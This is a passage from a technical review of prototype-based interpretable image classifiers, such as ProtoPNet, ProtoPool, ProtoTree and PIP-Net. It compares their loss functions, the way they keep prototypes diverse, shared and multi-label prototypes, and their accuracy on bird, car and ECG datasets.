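Another way to get variety is to train two sets of prototypes with opposite aims. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from TesNet's, observe that the original clustering and separation losses together favor prototypes far from the boundary between classes, which may represent easy features such as the background. A support vector machine, a classic type of classifier, relies instead on the training examples closest to the boundary.

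Their network, ST-ProtoPNet, trains a "trivial" set far from the boundary and a "support" set near it, on a shared backbone. Both sets keep the cluster, separation and orthogonality terms. The support set adds a closeness loss and the trivial set a discrimination loss:

$$L_{\text{close}}=-\sum_{c<c'}\min_{\mathbf{p}\in P_c,\;\mathbf{q}\in P_{c'}}\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{q},\qquad
L_{\text{disc}}=\sum_{c<c'}\max_{\mathbf{p}\in P_c,\;\mathbf{q}\in P_{c'}}\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{q}.$$

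*P*_c is the set of prototypes of class *c*, and **p**ᵀ**q** is the cosine similarity of two prototypes of length 1. For every pair of classes, the closeness loss pulls the two least similar prototypes together, and the discrimination loss pushes the two most similar ones apart.

The table gives accuracy on uncropped birds with ResNet-50 and on dogs with ResNet-34. The baseline uses only the cluster, separation and orthogonality terms.

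| Training | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.5% | 80.9% |
| Trivial set only | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Support set only | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Both sets | 88.0% | 83.4% |

Combining two sets of prototypes usually helps a classifier, whatever the sets contain. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained networks with two support sets or two trivial sets. On cropped bird images, networks with one set of each kind were 0.4 to 0.8 points more accurate than networks with two support sets across six backbones, so the two kinds seem to contain different information. The advantage of support prototypes alone is harder to interpret, because the support set also used a separation weight of 0.48 instead of 0.08.

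In a small test with five bird species, some trivial prototypes of albatrosses showed the sea, while the support prototypes showed only parts of birds, such as heads and bellies. The difference was smaller on the full test set, where 63.1% of the heat map fell inside the bird's outline for trivial prototypes and 63.9% for support prototypes, compared with 48.7% for ProtoPNet. Within each set, only the orthogonality penalty discourages duplicates, and nothing prevents both sets from including the same head.

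### Giving every prototype something to match

Duplicates and unused prototypes can also arise because the cluster loss pulls only one prototype per image. In *EPPNet*, short for Enhanced Prototypical Part Network, the pull reaches several. Atote and Sanchez (2024), in *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, replaced the smallest distance with the average of the *q* smallest:

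$$L_{\text{mean-cluster}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{q}\sum_{r=1}^{q}d_i^{(r)},$$

where *d*ᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the *r*-th smallest squared distance between a patch of image *i* and a prototype of its class. With *q* = 1, this is the original cluster loss. With ten prototypes per class, raising *q* from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on birds from 73.3% to 78.9% with VGG-19 and from 78.1% to 81.9% with DenseNet-161. The smallest gain among five backbones was 1.7 points, and values above 10 brought nothing more.

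Atote and Sanchez describe one detail of this loss in two incompatible ways, and neither version requires different prototypes to match different patches. Their definition removes a patch from the search once it has supplied one of the distances, but they later write that one patch can pair with several prototypes. If patches can be reused, ten copies of a head prototype close to one head patch give an excellent score, so the loss draws prototypes together. If each patch counts only once, a single prototype can still supply all ten distances by matching ten patches of similar plumage.

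With ResNet-50, randomly deleting half of the prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points in EPPNet and 3.1 points in ProtoPNet. The EPPNet paper interprets the smaller drop as a sign that EPPNet's prototypes are meaningful, but one would also expect a smaller drop if many of them were interchangeable.

ProtoPointNet has a coverage term that reduces the distance from each prototype to the nearest point of any scan of its class in the current batch. This restores the requirement from Li and colleagues' 2017 network that every prototype lie near some training data, which ProtoPNet had dropped. The term pulls unused prototypes toward the data but does not discourage several of them from gathering at the same point. The distance penalty does that.

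Jose and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing either term. They compared their prototype classifier with a simpler classifier on the same features, using the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Over five dental classification tasks, the prototype classifier averaged 0.724 and the simpler one averaged 0.761. The difference is uncertain because there were only 30 test patients.

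Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, require different prototypes to account for different patches. They first separate the bird from the background, then divide the bird patches of each species among its prototypes. The division maximizes the total similarity between patches and their prototypes under two rules: every patch belongs to exactly one prototype, and all prototypes receive about the same number of patches. Each prototype then moves slightly towards the average of its patches:

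$$\mathbf{p}_k\leftarrow 0.99\,\mathbf{p}_k+0.01\,\bar{\mathbf{z}}_k .$$

Here **z̄**_k is the average of the patches that belong to prototype *k*. The backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, and it stays frozen during this stage. Afterwards the prototypes stay fixed while training adjusts a few layers added to the backbone. A loss then pulls each patch towards its own prototype and away from the other prototypes of the same class. The method has no cluster or separation loss in the original sense, and only the cross-entropy loss keeps classes apart.

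Zhu and colleagues measure duplication by drawing a box of fixed size around the point where each prototype responds most strongly. Their distinctiveness score is 100% minus the average overlap between the boxes of prototypes in the same class. They retrained several older designs on the same backbone, so this is one of the few direct comparisons of prototype variety. The table shows results on birds.

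| Design | Distinctiveness, 3 prototypes per class | Distinctiveness, 5 prototypes per class | Accuracy, 5 prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 5.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 5.9% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| TesNet | 41.2% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 86.4% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet's prototypes overlapped almost completely, yet the network was only 2.6 points less accurate than the best design. ProtoPNet's very low scores are partly due to a poor fit with this backbone, since its strongest responses were mostly outside the bird. TesNet did much better, possibly because of its orthogonality penalty, although Deformable ProtoPNet also has such a penalty, with a higher weight, and scored no better than ProtoPNet.

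Without the rules for dividing the patches, distinctiveness was 49.5% and accuracy only 9.3%. Equal shares are still a crude assumption, because a wing covers many more patches than an eye. A wing may therefore be split among several prototypes, while an eye shares one with the rest of the head.

High distinctiveness also doesn't guarantee useful prototypes. Prototypes that mark a branch, a leaf and the sky are distinct but do little to help identify a bird. In the supplement to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, leaving the background in lowered distinctiveness only from 94.5% to 94.2%, but consistency in marking the same bird part fell from 66.4% to 29.7%.

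### One attention head per prototype

The network's structure can also keep prototypes apart. In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) insert a self-attention layer between the backbone and the prototypes. The layer has several parallel heads, each of which recalculates every patch as a mixture of all patches, using its own learned weights. Their design, DAPL, has ten heads and ten prototypes per class, and compares each prototype only with the output of its own head.

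DAPL keeps the cluster and separation losses and adds a contrastive term. This term requires each head's output to match its own prototypes better than those of other heads, by a set margin. A further term, which is optional, uses masks of the bird to penalize prototypes that respond too strongly outside it.

Lin and Wright compare prototypes with the annotated bird parts. Their coverage score combines the share of prototypes that mark at least one part with the share of parts that at least one prototype marks. Their diversity score is

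$$1-\frac{\text{redundancy}+\text{imbalance}}{2},$$

where redundancy is the overlap between prototypes that mark the same part, and imbalance measures how unevenly the prototypes are spread over the parts. The table shows results on birds with DenseNet-161.

| Design | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.13% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| DAPL without masks | 81.57% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
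| DAPL with masks | 81.69% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

More than half of the gain in diversity comes from the masks, which are separate from the attention heads. The rest comes from the heads and the contrastive term together, and no experiment removes only the one-to-one assignment. None of the three older designs in the comparison has an orthogonality penalty, so the results don't show whether separate heads work better than the penalty in TesNet.

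The separate heads rule out one kind of duplication, because two prototypes of a class are never compared with the same vectors. But both heads receive the whole image, so one could encode the color of the wing and the other its stripes. Both prototypes would then highlight the wing.

### Neural collapse as an explanation

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that adding penalties cannot prevent prototype collapse, because the cross-entropy loss makes it inevitable. Their argument builds on neural collapse, which occurs in ordinary classifiers. Once a network classifies its training images almost perfectly, further training moves the feature vectors of each class towards their average, and the averages of different classes spread out at equal angles.

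They apply this pattern to individual patches. In the limit, they write, every patch of every image of class *c* approaches a single vector **μ**_c. Prototypes that try to match these patches must approach it too:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbf{p}_{c,k}^{(t)}=\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\quad\text{for every prototype }k,$$

where *t* is training time. All ten prototypes of the class would then be the same vector.

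The weak step is the move from images to patches. An ordinary classifier usually averages the patch vectors of an image into one vector before its last layer, and neural collapse describes these pooled vectors. Let **z**ᵢₗ be patch *l* of image *i*, **z̄**ᵢ the average of that image's patches, *n* the number of images in the class, and *L* the number of patches per image. The spread of the patches around the class average has two components:

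$$\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i,l}\|\mathbf{z}_{il}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_c\|^2+\frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i,l}\|\mathbf{z}_{il}-\bar{\mathbf{z}}_i\|^2 .$$

Neural collapse reduces the differences between images (the first term on the right) but does not restrict the differences between patches of the same image (the second term). Suppose every photograph of a species has one head patch with feature vector (1, 0) and one wing patch with feature vector (0, 1). The patch vectors of every image then average to (0.5, 0.5), so the pooled vectors have collapsed completely, but the head and wing vectors still differ.

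ProtoPNet's last layer receives 2,000 similarity scores, not an average of the patches. Collapse at that layer would mean that all photographs of a species have the same 2,000 scores. This can happen even if the species' ten prototypes all differ, provided that every photograph shows all ten parts equally clearly.

The cross-entropy loss can still reduce variety because, as noted earlier, it can favor copies of whichever part is most reliable. Zhu and colleagues measured a prototype distinctiveness of 96.1% before they adjusted the backbone and 80.4% after training with the cross-entropy loss alone, although the prototypes themselves had not moved. The training must have changed the patches so that different prototypes responded to the same places. Adding the loss that ties patches to their own prototypes raised distinctiveness to 96.7%. This supports a weaker version of the argument, in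 which cross-entropy reduces variety but a suitable penalty can offset the effect.

### Orthogonality as a hard constraint

The remedy that Jia and colleagues propose, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes or AMP, allows only orthogonal prototypes. The prototypes of class *c* form the columns of a matrix **U**_c that must always satisfy

$$\mathbf{U}_c^{\top}\mathbf{U}_c=\mathbf{I}.$$

The set of all such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold. An ordinary gradient step would leave this set, so AMP first removes the part of the step that would break the condition to first order. It then restores exact right angles with a QR decomposition, which in effect takes the vectors one by one, subtracts any overlap with the earlier ones, and rescales the result to length 1. Because the prototypes of a class stay at right angles, no two of them can merge, however strongly the cross-entropy loss pulls them together.

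AMP also scores images differently. The total for class *c* is

$$\sum_{k}\sigma_{c,k}\,\max_{\mathbf{z}\in F}\,(\mathbf{u}_{c,k}^{\top}\mathbf{z})^2,$$

where *F* is the set of patches of the image, **u**_c,k is prototype *k* of the class, and σ_c,k is a learned weight that cannot be negative. A penalty drives many of these weights to exactly zero. Each class starts with ten prototypes, but most bird images activate only three, and most car images four. Because the score squares the match, a patch that points in exactly the opposite direction from a prototype scores as high as one that points the same way, which weakens the claim that one part "looks like" another.

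AMP has no cluster loss or separation loss. It illustrates each prototype with the training patch that responds to it most strongly, but doesn't replace the prototype with that patch. Such a replacement, called projection, would generally destroy the right angles between prototypes, since real patches of the same bird need not be orthogonal. TesNet does project its prototypes, so its penalty shapes them during training but doesn't guarantee that the final prototypes are orthogonal.

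Right angles between prototypes don't ensure that they mark different places. Take two orthogonal prototypes, (1, 0) for redness and (0, 1) for streaks, and an image with a breast patch at (0.8, 0.6) and a sky patch at (0.1, 0.1). The squared matches are:

| | Breast patch | Sky patch |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype (1, 0) | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Prototype (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Both prototypes mark the breast. Similar prototypes can also mark different parts. If the head patch is at (1, 0) and the wing patch is at (0.8, 0.6), two prototypes at these points mark the head and the wing, although their cosine similarity is 0.8. An orthogonality penalty would still push them apart.

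The neural collapse argument has the same problem. If every patch of a class approached **μ**_c, each prototype would respond equally to every part of the image, and the heat maps would be flat. Making the prototypes orthogonal could not restore differences between parts that the backbone had removed. But AMP's heat maps highlight heads and wings, so the patches had evidently not collapsed.

Jia and colleagues recognize that orthogonality is not enough and add two terms that act on the heat maps. One rewards maps concentrated in a small area. The other penalizes overlap, measured as the cosine similarity between the heat maps of two active prototypes. Both are soft penalties with weights of 0.01.

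They removed each component in turn. The table gives results on birds, including stability under small changes to the image.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AMP | 88.4% | 76.8 | 49.2 |
| No orthogonality constraint | 85.2% | 65.0 | 44.2 |
| No learned prototype weights | 87.9% | 75.8 | 47.6 |
| No concentration term | 87.0% | 73.2 | 47.8 |
| No overlap penalty | 88.1% | 74.6 | 48.6 |

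The constraint matters most. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and consistency by 11.8, well beyond the variation of about 0.3 and 1.8 reported for the full model. On cars, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.2% and consistency from 50.2 to 41.2.

The comparison doesn't prove that the constraint works by preventing duplicates, because none of its scores measures duplication. For example, ten prototypes that all mark the head in every photograph would have perfect consistency. The constraint also fixes the length of every prototype, which affects a score based on squared matches, so some of the benefit may come from more stable training.

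### Penalties compared with built-in constraints

Jia and colleagues maintain that cross-entropy systematically overpowers soft penalties. Their ablation can't establish this because it compares a hard constraint with no constraint, not with a soft orthogonality penalty on the same network. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, TesNet, which uses a soft penalty, kept its prototypes apart with a distinctiveness of 81.9%, although this fell to 41.2% with three prototypes per class. The penalty in Deformable ProtoPNet failed almost completely, with a distinctiveness of 10.3%.

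A hard constraint has no weight to tune, and it holds throughout training. But it guarantees only the property the designer specified, whether that is orthogonality, equal shares of the patches or separate attention heads. Readers of the explanation want the prototypes to show different parts of the bird, and each of these properties can hold when they don't. AMP's overlap penalty targets this more directly, but it is soft, and removing it changed the scores only slightly with the orthogonality constraint in place.

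Diversity constraints can also force prototypes to differ when a species has few distinguishing features. If only three parts of a bird distinguish it from its relatives, some of its ten orthogonal prototypes must represent minor details or background. AMP addresses this by switching off prototypes, while DAPL and Zhu and colleagues' method identify the background. The results suggest that a diversity term works best when combined with a way to discard useless prototypes.

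The cluster and separation losses contribute little to the variety among prototypes of one class. TesNet, DAPL and ProtoPointNet keep these losses but add other terms to encourage variety, while AMP and Zhu and colleagues' method reach high accuracy and varied prototypes without them. A network trained with the original losses may still have similar prototypes, so the overlap of its heat maps is worth measuring directly.

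## When classes share features: shared prototypes and multiple labels

The separation loss treats every close match between an image and another class's prototype as an error. This is reasonable if each useful feature belongs to a single class, but many bird species have the same eye, bill or wing pattern. ProtoPNet gives each species ten prototypes of its own, so it has no way to record that two species share a part.

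### Two species with the same striped wing

Suppose species A and B have identical striped wings and differ only in crown color. A has a wing prototype, and the wing in a photograph of B lies at a squared distance of 0.02 from it. A birdwatcher would call this match correct, but the photograph contributes −0.02 to the separation loss, which is almost the worst possible value.

If B has no wing prototype, the match also raises the cross-entropy loss, because its similarity score of 3.93 puts B, the correct species, 5.9 points behind A. Training can avoid this by moving A's prototype from the wing to another part, but then the network loses a feature that distinguishes both species from most others. Alternatively, B can get a wing prototype too. Together, the two prototypes change A's and B's scores by the same amount and put both species 5.9 points ahead of each of the other 198.

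Giving classes A and B separate copies of the striped-wing prototype solves the problem for the cross-entropy loss but not for the separation loss, because every photograph of B still lies close to A's copy. The separation loss can improve only if the backbone maps the two wings to different places in latent space. Since the wings look the same, the backbone has to use other cues, such as neighboring feathers or the usual background. A reader would then see two pictures of the same striped wing with very different similarity scores and would have no visible reason for the difference.

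Rymarczyk and colleagues found such pairs in trained networks. Two prototypes of a bright belly with grayish wings lay far apart in latent space, as did two prototypes of a car's fender. These are selected examples, and the cross-entropy loss may account for part of the distance.

### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare, the design that Rymarczyk and colleagues proposed, keeps both losses unchanged and repairs the result afterwards. It trains an ordinary ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and then merges the most similar ones in small steps. Latent distance is a poor guide to similarity here, so ProtoPShare compares how two prototypes respond to the training images:

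$$\mathrm{similarity}(\mathbf{p},\tilde{\mathbf{p}})=\frac{1}{\sum_i\big(s_i(\mathbf{p})-s_i(\tilde{\mathbf{p}})\big)^2},$$

where *s*ᵢ(**p**) is the similarity score of prototype **p** for training image *i*. Two wing prototypes count as similar if they score high on the same photographs and low on the same others, wherever they lie in latent space. The measure works less well the more completely training has separated them. If A's copy responded only to photographs of A, and B's copy only to photographs of B, the pair would look less similar.

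For each pair, ProtoPShare deletes one prototype and adds its last-layer weights to the other's. The striped wing then has a single prototype with a positive weight for both species. ProtoPShare trains only the last layer after each step, so neither the cluster loss nor the separation loss affects the merged prototypes.

In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 classes merged into one that represents a belly brighter than the wings. Rymarczyk and colleagues also asked 57 people to choose the more consistent of two pairs of prototypes. Of 285 answers, 195 favored the pair with similar responses and 61 favored the pair closest in latent space. This result supports the view that latent distance had become unreliable.

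Merging 2,000 prototypes into 400 gave 74.7% accuracy with ResNet-34, compared with 79.2% for the original ProtoPNet. A ProtoPNet that started with 400 prototypes, two per species, reached 72.6%. A network that shared 400 prototypes among all classes from the start, trained with only the cross-entropy loss, reached 68.3%.

### A common pool of prototypes

ProtoPool learns during training which classes share a prototype. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) gave it a pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species, and ten slots for each species. Each slot assigns a probability to every prototype, and its score is the average of the prototypes' scores weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities all start at about 0.005. Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the softmax and gradually sharpens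 it, then concentrates each slot on a single prototype.

The cluster and separation losses keep their usual weights, but the slots now determine which prototypes belong to a class. Once the striped-wing prototype fills a slot in both A and B, it belongs to both classes. The cluster loss can then pull it towards the wings of either species, and the separation loss now pushes it away only from photographs of species that don't use it.

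This works only if each slot ends up assigned to a definite prototype. When Rymarczyk and colleagues used an ordinary softmax, the prototypes usually converged to a single point, even with a higher separation weight. A likely reason is that every prototype then belonged partly to every class, so the cluster loss pulled on the same vectors that the separation loss pushed away.

A further term stops a species from filling several slots with the same prototype. If **q**₁ to **q**₁₀ are the slots of one species, the term is

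$$L_{\text{slots}}=\sum_{j<k}\frac{\mathbf{q}_j\cdot\mathbf{q}_k}{\|\mathbf{q}_j\|\,\|\mathbf{q}_k\|}.$$

This loss term resembles TesNet's orthogonality loss but compares the slots instead of the prototypes, so it does not penalize two separate prototypes that both show the wing. With a ResNet-50 backbone pretrained on iNaturalist, accuracy was 85.5% for the full design, 82.4% without this term, 80.3% with an ordinary softmax, and 65.1% with an ordinary softmax and without this term.

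In one trained ProtoPool, the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler shared four prototypes of yellow feathers, and each had three of its own for the head and wings, much as the striped-wing example requires. But a small pool doesn't work well with every backbone. With DenseNet-121, ProtoPool reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet.

### A decision tree without either loss

ProtoTree has no class-owned prototypes and uses neither the cluster loss nor the separation loss. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed one prototype at each fork of a binary tree. An image takes the right-hand branch with probability

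$$\exp\!\big(-\min_{\mathbf{z}}\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|\big)$$

and the left-hand branch otherwise. Each leaf at the end of a path holds a probability for every species, and the prediction averages the leaves according to how likely the image is to reach them. One fork is enough for the striped wing. Both species go right there, and a later fork separates them by the color of the crown.

Training uses only the cross-entropy loss, yet the prototypes ended up at an average distance of 0.002 from their nearest training patches, so projection changed accuracy by less than 0.01 points. They ended up this close because the routing rule sends an image down the right-hand branch with 99% probability only if its nearest patch is within about 0.01 of the prototype. Almost exact matches therefore reduce the cross-entropy loss, which can keep prototypes close to real patches without a cluster loss.

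The tree for the bird photographs starts with 511 prototypes, and removing branches whose leaves favor no species reduces that to about 202. A person can then follow a single path to the most probable leaf. Accuracy is 82.2% with or without this shortcut, and the path has 8.3 prototypes on average and never more than nine.

That path usually includes features the bird lacks. In one example, ProtoTree recognizes a scarlet tanager by its red chest, its black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that such a tree could call a bird a sparrow because it lacks red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, even though many other species also lack these features. ProtoPNet's last layer discourages this kind of reasoning from absent features.

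The prototypes near the root are also sometimes hard to interpret, probably because each has to split a large, varied group of species in two. Elsewhere in a tree, Nauta and colleagues found a prototype of a green leaf that separated the gray catbird from the black tern, a bird usually photographed against sky or water.

### Agreement between two views of an image

Losses based on class labels can make prototypes ambiguous even when classes share no features. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, illustrates this with cartoon pictures that belong to one class if they contain a sun or a dog, and to another if they contain neither. A backbone that maps suns and dogs to the same vector can represent the first class with a single prototype. The cluster loss is then close to zero and the classes are well separated, but the prototype means "sun or dog", and a picture of a sun doesn't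 show that.

PIP-Net replaces both losses with terms that don't use class labels. It has no prototype vectors. Each number in a patch vector stands for one prototype, and a softmax makes the numbers add up to 1, so they act as probabilities that the patch shows each prototype. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, and an alignment loss compares the corresponding patches **z**′ and **z**″:

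$$L_A=-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\big(\mathbf{z}'_l\cdot\mathbf{z}''_l\big),$$

where *L* is the number of patches. The loss is zero only if both versions of every patch give their whole probability to the same prototype. If both versions of a patch give 0.9 to one prototype and 0.1 to another, that patch contributes 0.20. If both divide the probability equally between two prototypes, it contributes 0.69, even though the versions agree perfectly. The loss therefore rewards a definite choice as well as agreement.

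The network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every patch in every photograph the same prototype. A second term prevents that:

$$L_T=-\frac{1}{D}\sum_{c=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b s_{bc}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big).$$

Here *D* is the number of prototypes, and *s*_bc is the highest probability of prototype *c* in any patch of image *b*. The inner sum runs over the images in one training batch. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 and reaches 0.995 when the sum is 3. Every prototype must therefore appear somewhere in the batch, but appearing often brings little further reward.

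PIP-Net trains with these two terms alone for ten passes through the data, then adds a classification loss, the only term that distinguishes species, for 60 more. The last layer has no negative weights. A striped-wing prototype can have positive weights for both species A and B, and no term penalizes a match with either.

The label-free terms don't rule out "sun or dog" prototypes. A network can assign suns and dogs to the same prototype as long as each picture agrees with its altered version, although the need to use every prototype discourages this. With a ResNet-50 backbone, after label-free training alone, an average of 29% of a prototype's ten most similar test patches showed the same bird part. Class labels helped make the prototypes more consistent, as the figure was 65% after full training, compared with 46% for ProtoPNet.

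### Accuracy and the amount to read

The table compares the designs on CUB-200-2011. Nauta and colleagues collected the accuracies and prototype counts, except for the last-column values of the first three designs, which follow from the number of prototypes or slots per class. For PIP-Net, "active" means a presence score above 0.1.

| Design and backbone | Accuracy | Prototypes in total | Active in one decision | Supporting the predicted species |
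|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| ProtoPShare, ResNet-34 | 74.7% | 400 | 400 | up to 10 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.5% | 202 | 202 | up to 10 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 82.2% | 202 | 8.3 | one path of 8.3 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 5 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 4 |

Sharing reduces the number of prototypes, but the table doesn't show that it raises accuracy. With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3%, only about a point more than ProtoPNet. The Euclidean ProtoPNet of Moffett and colleagues reached 84.5% with the same backbone and pretraining, so the pretraining probably accounts for most of ProtoPool's and ProtoTree's lead in the table.

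The figure of 2,000 also overstates how many prototypes a reader has to examine. ProtoPNet scores every prototype, but someone who wants to know why it predicted one species rather than another can start with the ten prototypes for each. On that basis, PIP-Net reduces the number to examine for the predicted species from ten to four or five.

Even PIP-Net's small numbers depend on how prototypes are counted. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) used a PIP-Net with a coarser grid of patches and counted every prototype that scored at least a tenth as high as the best one. They found about 68 per bird photograph.

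### Images with several correct labels

Class ownership causes a different problem when one image has several correct labels. A photograph of a zebra may have the labels "stripes" and "hooves", each with its own prototypes. The original losses don't specify which prototypes should attract this photograph and which should repel it.

Schlinge and colleagues average both losses over the labels. If *Y*ᵢ is the set of correct labels of image *i*, and *P*ₖ is the set of prototypes that belong to label *k*, then

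$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{|Y_i|}\sum_{k\in Y_i}\min_{j\in P_k}d_{ij},\qquad
\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{1}{|Y_i|}\sum_{k\in Y_i}\min_{j\notin P_k}d_{ij}.$$

The first formula requires the image to lie near a prototype of each correct label. In the second, when *k* is "stripes", the search for the nearest outside prototype includes the prototypes for "hooves", even though the zebra has hooves.

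*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a network for reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), avoids this by pulling each recording towards the best-matching prototype of any correct label and pushing it away only from prototypes of labels it doesn't have. It uses cosine similarity, but the same rule can be written with distances. Suppose the zebra photograph is at squared distance 0.1 from the nearest "stripes" prototype, 0.2 from the nearest "hooves" prototype, and 0.9 from the nearest prototype of an absent label.

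| | Average over labels | Any correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster loss | (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Prototypes pulled | stripes and hooves | stripes only |
| Separation loss | −(0.2 + 0.1)/2 = −0.15 | −0.9 |
| Prototypes pushed | hooves and stripes | absent label only |

Each version gets one of the two losses right. In the averaged version, the separation loss pushes both correct prototypes away and does nothing to the wrong one. With the usual weights, the cluster loss is ten times as strong, so the correct prototypes are still pulled closer, but 10% more weakly. In the ProtoECGNet version, the separation loss works as intended, but the cluster loss has no effect on "hooves" as long as "stripes" matches better. Combining the averaged cluster loss with ProtoECGNet's separation loss would avoid both problems.

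The classification loss also has to change, because softmax forces the label probabilities to sum to 1. A common replacement is binary cross-entropy, which treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question. Schlinge and colleagues instead chose a multi-label margin loss, because binary cross-entropy tends to produce negative last-layer weights for absent labels, which the third stage of training is supposed to remove. The margin loss requires only that every correct label score higher than every absent one by a set margin.

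This choice did not keep the weights positive. On photographs of animals with 49 visible attributes as labels, their ProtoPNet had almost as many negative weights as positive ones, while ProtoPool had about one negative for every four positive. The margin loss also can't give rare labels extra weight, which Schlinge and colleagues suspect lowered PIP-Net's accuracy.

### Diagnoses that occur together

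ProtoECGNet uses a dataset of 21,799 ten-second ECG recordings with 71 labels. Some of these diagnoses, such as different forms of heart attack, often occur together and produce similar traces. Each diagnosis has its own prototypes, but an additional loss allows the prototypes of related diagnoses to stay close.

The loss relies on a number *C*_jk for each pair of prototypes: the number of training recordings with both diagnoses, divided by the number with at least one of them. If 100 recordings have the first diagnosis, 80 have the second and 60 have both, then *C*_jk = 60/120 = 0.5. With *S*_jk as the similarity between the two prototypes and *P* as the number of prototypes, the contrastive loss is

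$$L_{\text{con}}=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\left(\frac{\sum_{j,k}C_{jk}S_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}C_{jk}}-\frac{\sum_{j,k}(1-C_{jk})S_{jk}}{\sum_{j,k}(1-C_{jk})}\right).$$

The first fraction is the average similarity between prototypes whose diagnoses occur together, and the second is the average for those whose diagnoses don't. Training increases the gap between them. In the striped-wing example, this would let A and B keep separate copies of the wing without forcing the copies apart.

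By this definition, *C*_jk is 1 for two prototypes of the same diagnosis, so the loss pulls these together most strongly and encourages prototype collapse. ProtoECGNet's orthogonality loss opposes this collapse, but it applies to all pairs of prototypes, including those of related diagnoses, so the two losses partly counteract each other.

The contrastive loss improved results in all eight configurations that Sethi and colleagues tested. It raised the complete model's area under the ROC curve, averaged over the 71 labels, from 0.886 to 0.913. This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of recordings. An ordinary network reached 0.925. When common diagnoses were given more weight, the complete model's average rose from 0.880 to 0.907, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. All versions included the cluster and separation losses, so the contribution of those two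 losses is unknown.

A cardiologist and an internist rated how typical each prototype was of its diagnosis, on a scale from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's average was 4.29 and the internist's was 3.59. They rated only the model with the contrastive loss, so the ratings don't show whether this loss improved the prototypes or only the predictions.

### Reading a prototype without an owner

Each ProtoPNet prototype belongs to one class, so a row of the scoring sheet means that part of the image looks like a part typical of that species. When a prototype is shared, the row means that the part looks like one found in species A, B and perhaps several others. This is evidence for A over species without the feature, but not for A over B. To interpret the row, the reader needs to know which classes use the prototype and with what weights. In one ProtoPool network, nine car models shared a prototype of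 a convex tailgate. Most were luxury cars, but the Fiat 500 also used it.

The image shown for a shared prototype may come from a class other than the predicted one. ProtoPool replaces a shared prototype with the nearest patch from any class that uses it, and ProtoTree chooses from all training images. A photograph of species B can therefore be used to explain why a bird was classified as species A. That is fair if the two species' wings really are the same, but confusing if the reader expects to see an example of A.

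Sharing also makes the separation loss less effective at keeping prototypes off the background, because shared prototypes can represent sky and branches that appear across classes. Consistent with this, Schlinge and colleagues found that prototypes overlapped more with the background in ProtoPool and PIP-Net than in ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues' pruning rule doesn't help here, because even a good shared prototype has neighbors from several species.

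Shared prototypes show which classes the network treats as similar. In a ProtoPShare model trained on cars, the Audi S5 coupe shared four prototypes with the S5 convertible and none with the Acura RL sedan. ProtoPNet can't show this, because its separation loss pushes apart the prototypes that would reveal the resemblance.

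## Automatic tests of what finished prototypes represent

The cluster and separation losses act on vectors, so image patches that are close in latent space need not look alike. Researchers have run automatic tests of how well latent closeness matches visual similarity in trained networks, either by altering photographs and recording how the similarity scores change or by comparing prototypes with the annotated bird parts in CUB-200-2011. None of the tests below retrained ProtoPNet without the two losses, so evidence about their role comes from designs that keep the losses and change something else, and from designs that never had them.

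### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

A "this looks like that" explanation assumes that patches with a high similarity score look alike to a person, and that patches that look alike get a high score. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports exceptions to both.

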